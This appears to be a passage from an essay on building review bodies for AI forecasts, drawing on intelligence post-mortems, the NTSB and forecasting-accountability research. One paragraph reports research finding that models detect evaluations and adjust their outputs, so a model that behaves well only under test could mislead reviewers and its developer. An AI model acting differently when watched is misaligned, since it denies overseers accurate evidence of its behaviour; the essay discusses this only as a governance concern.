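In December 1973 an officer on the review staff finished a study of the coup in Chile. According to Shryock, the agency heads never discussed it and no senior official followed it up. An AI review body should address each recommendation to a named recipient and publish the reply, as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does. Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, reports that the Board rated 11 of the aviation regulator's 33 replies unacceptable after the midair collision near Washington.

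Publishing replies takes staff time and does not compel anyone to act. In February, the NTSB (2026) told Congress that a proposed law would leave out many of its recommendations, including one to require collision-warning technology in aircraft. Ortega would avoid such disputes by letting the government agency order every relevant AI company to make the changes its investigation called for. But investigators who can order a fix have a stake in showing that it worked, and a mistaken fix would reach every company at once. It seems safer for one body to investigate and another to give the orders, and for the second to publish its reasons whenever it refuses a recommendation.

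A review body also needs some protection against closure. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of its Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone networks. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a November proposal in Congress for a new board that would also cover AI. A board established by law would be harder to abolish, though Congress would still have to fund it.

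### Avoiding the opposite mistake

Tetlock and Mellers describe a cycle they call "accountability ping-pong". Critics attack an agency for missing a threat, so it issues warnings on weaker evidence. Others then attack it for false alarms, and it becomes more reluctant to warn. Neither change makes the agency better at telling danger from safety. In a chapter of the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), they write that analysts often have to answer more for following procedures than for being accurate.

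AI forecasters could easily fall into the same cycle. After the 2022 tournament, a general instruction to expect faster change would have corrected the errors about AI but worsened the errors about green technology. Reviewers should therefore report missed events and false alarms together.

Holding forecasters accountable for results may make them more accurate. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Forecasters who had to answer for their forecasts were more accurate than those who didn't, and accountability for outcomes improved accuracy. This is more direct evidence than anything in the intelligence agencies' own history, though the forecasters were tournament volunteers with no product to sell or budget to defend.

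A missed AI catastrophe could do far more harm than an unnecessary delay, so there is a serious case for officials to act on lower probabilities and accept more false alarms. A forecaster who believes the risk is 5% should still report 5%, and officials can decide that 5% is high enough to act on. Tetlock and Mellers want to keep judgements of probability and value separate in this way. They also want rival camps to agree beforehand on tests that could change their minds, which would suit the dispute over how fast AI will improve.

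### Where the comparison fails

With the right legal powers, bodies that review AI forecasts can obtain much of the kind of information that intelligence agencies had to guess. American analysts in 1960 had to estimate how many missiles the Soviet Union had built because they could not get the figures from Soviet factories. An AI company knows how its models perform and what incidents it has discovered, and a government can pass a law requiring it to disclose this.

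But the company also stands to gain or lose money from the forecast, and its interest is harder to predict than the Air Force's was in the missile gap. The company may play down dangers to avoid regulation or exaggerate its models' abilities to attract investors, so reviewers cannot correct for its interest by always adjusting in the same direction.

Some concealment may come from the models themselves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* cites research in which models detected that they were being evaluated with up to 80% accuracy and adjusted their outputs. A model that behaves well only during tests could mislead reviewers, and perhaps its own developer, much as India's hidden preparations for nuclear tests misled US analysts in 1998.

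AI forecasts often resolve faster than intelligence forecasts. On the MMLU general-knowledge test, introduced in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43%, and by 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Reviewers can therefore build a record of forecasters' accuracy on narrow technical questions within a few years. But they must keep replacing tests once models score near the maximum, and a good record during steady progress is weak evidence that a forecaster will foresee a sudden acceleration or a stall.

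The most important forecasts, those of when AI will match people at most work, have no track record because no one can score them until it happens. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 earlier predictions about AI in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from non-experts'.

AI forecasts can also affect the outcomes they predict, whereas Khrushchev did not build missiles to meet an American estimate. Chipmakers used Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as a planning target. A forecast of rapid AI progress may likewise attract the money that makes it come true, and a forecast of disaster may prompt the safeguards that prevent it.

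The survey *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that work on domestic AI safety rules is quite optimistic about building on frameworks from nuclear power and aviation. The intelligence record is less encouraging. *Limits of Prediction*, published in a CIA journal, lists the usual explanations in post-mortems, from groupthink to poor sharing of information, and calls for better preparation for a world that is partly "downright unpredictable". Sarma and colleagues raise a possible and more basic problem with AI forecasts. They report that AI researchers may not yet share standards for what counts as evidence of progress towards human-level AI, in which case more data alone will not settle their disagreements.

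A review body might find after ten years that no one can forecast AI well, and that would still be useful to know. Officials who learned that expert forecasts were no better than extending the trend could stop relying on them and instead fund safeguards that would help whether AI advanced quickly or slowly.
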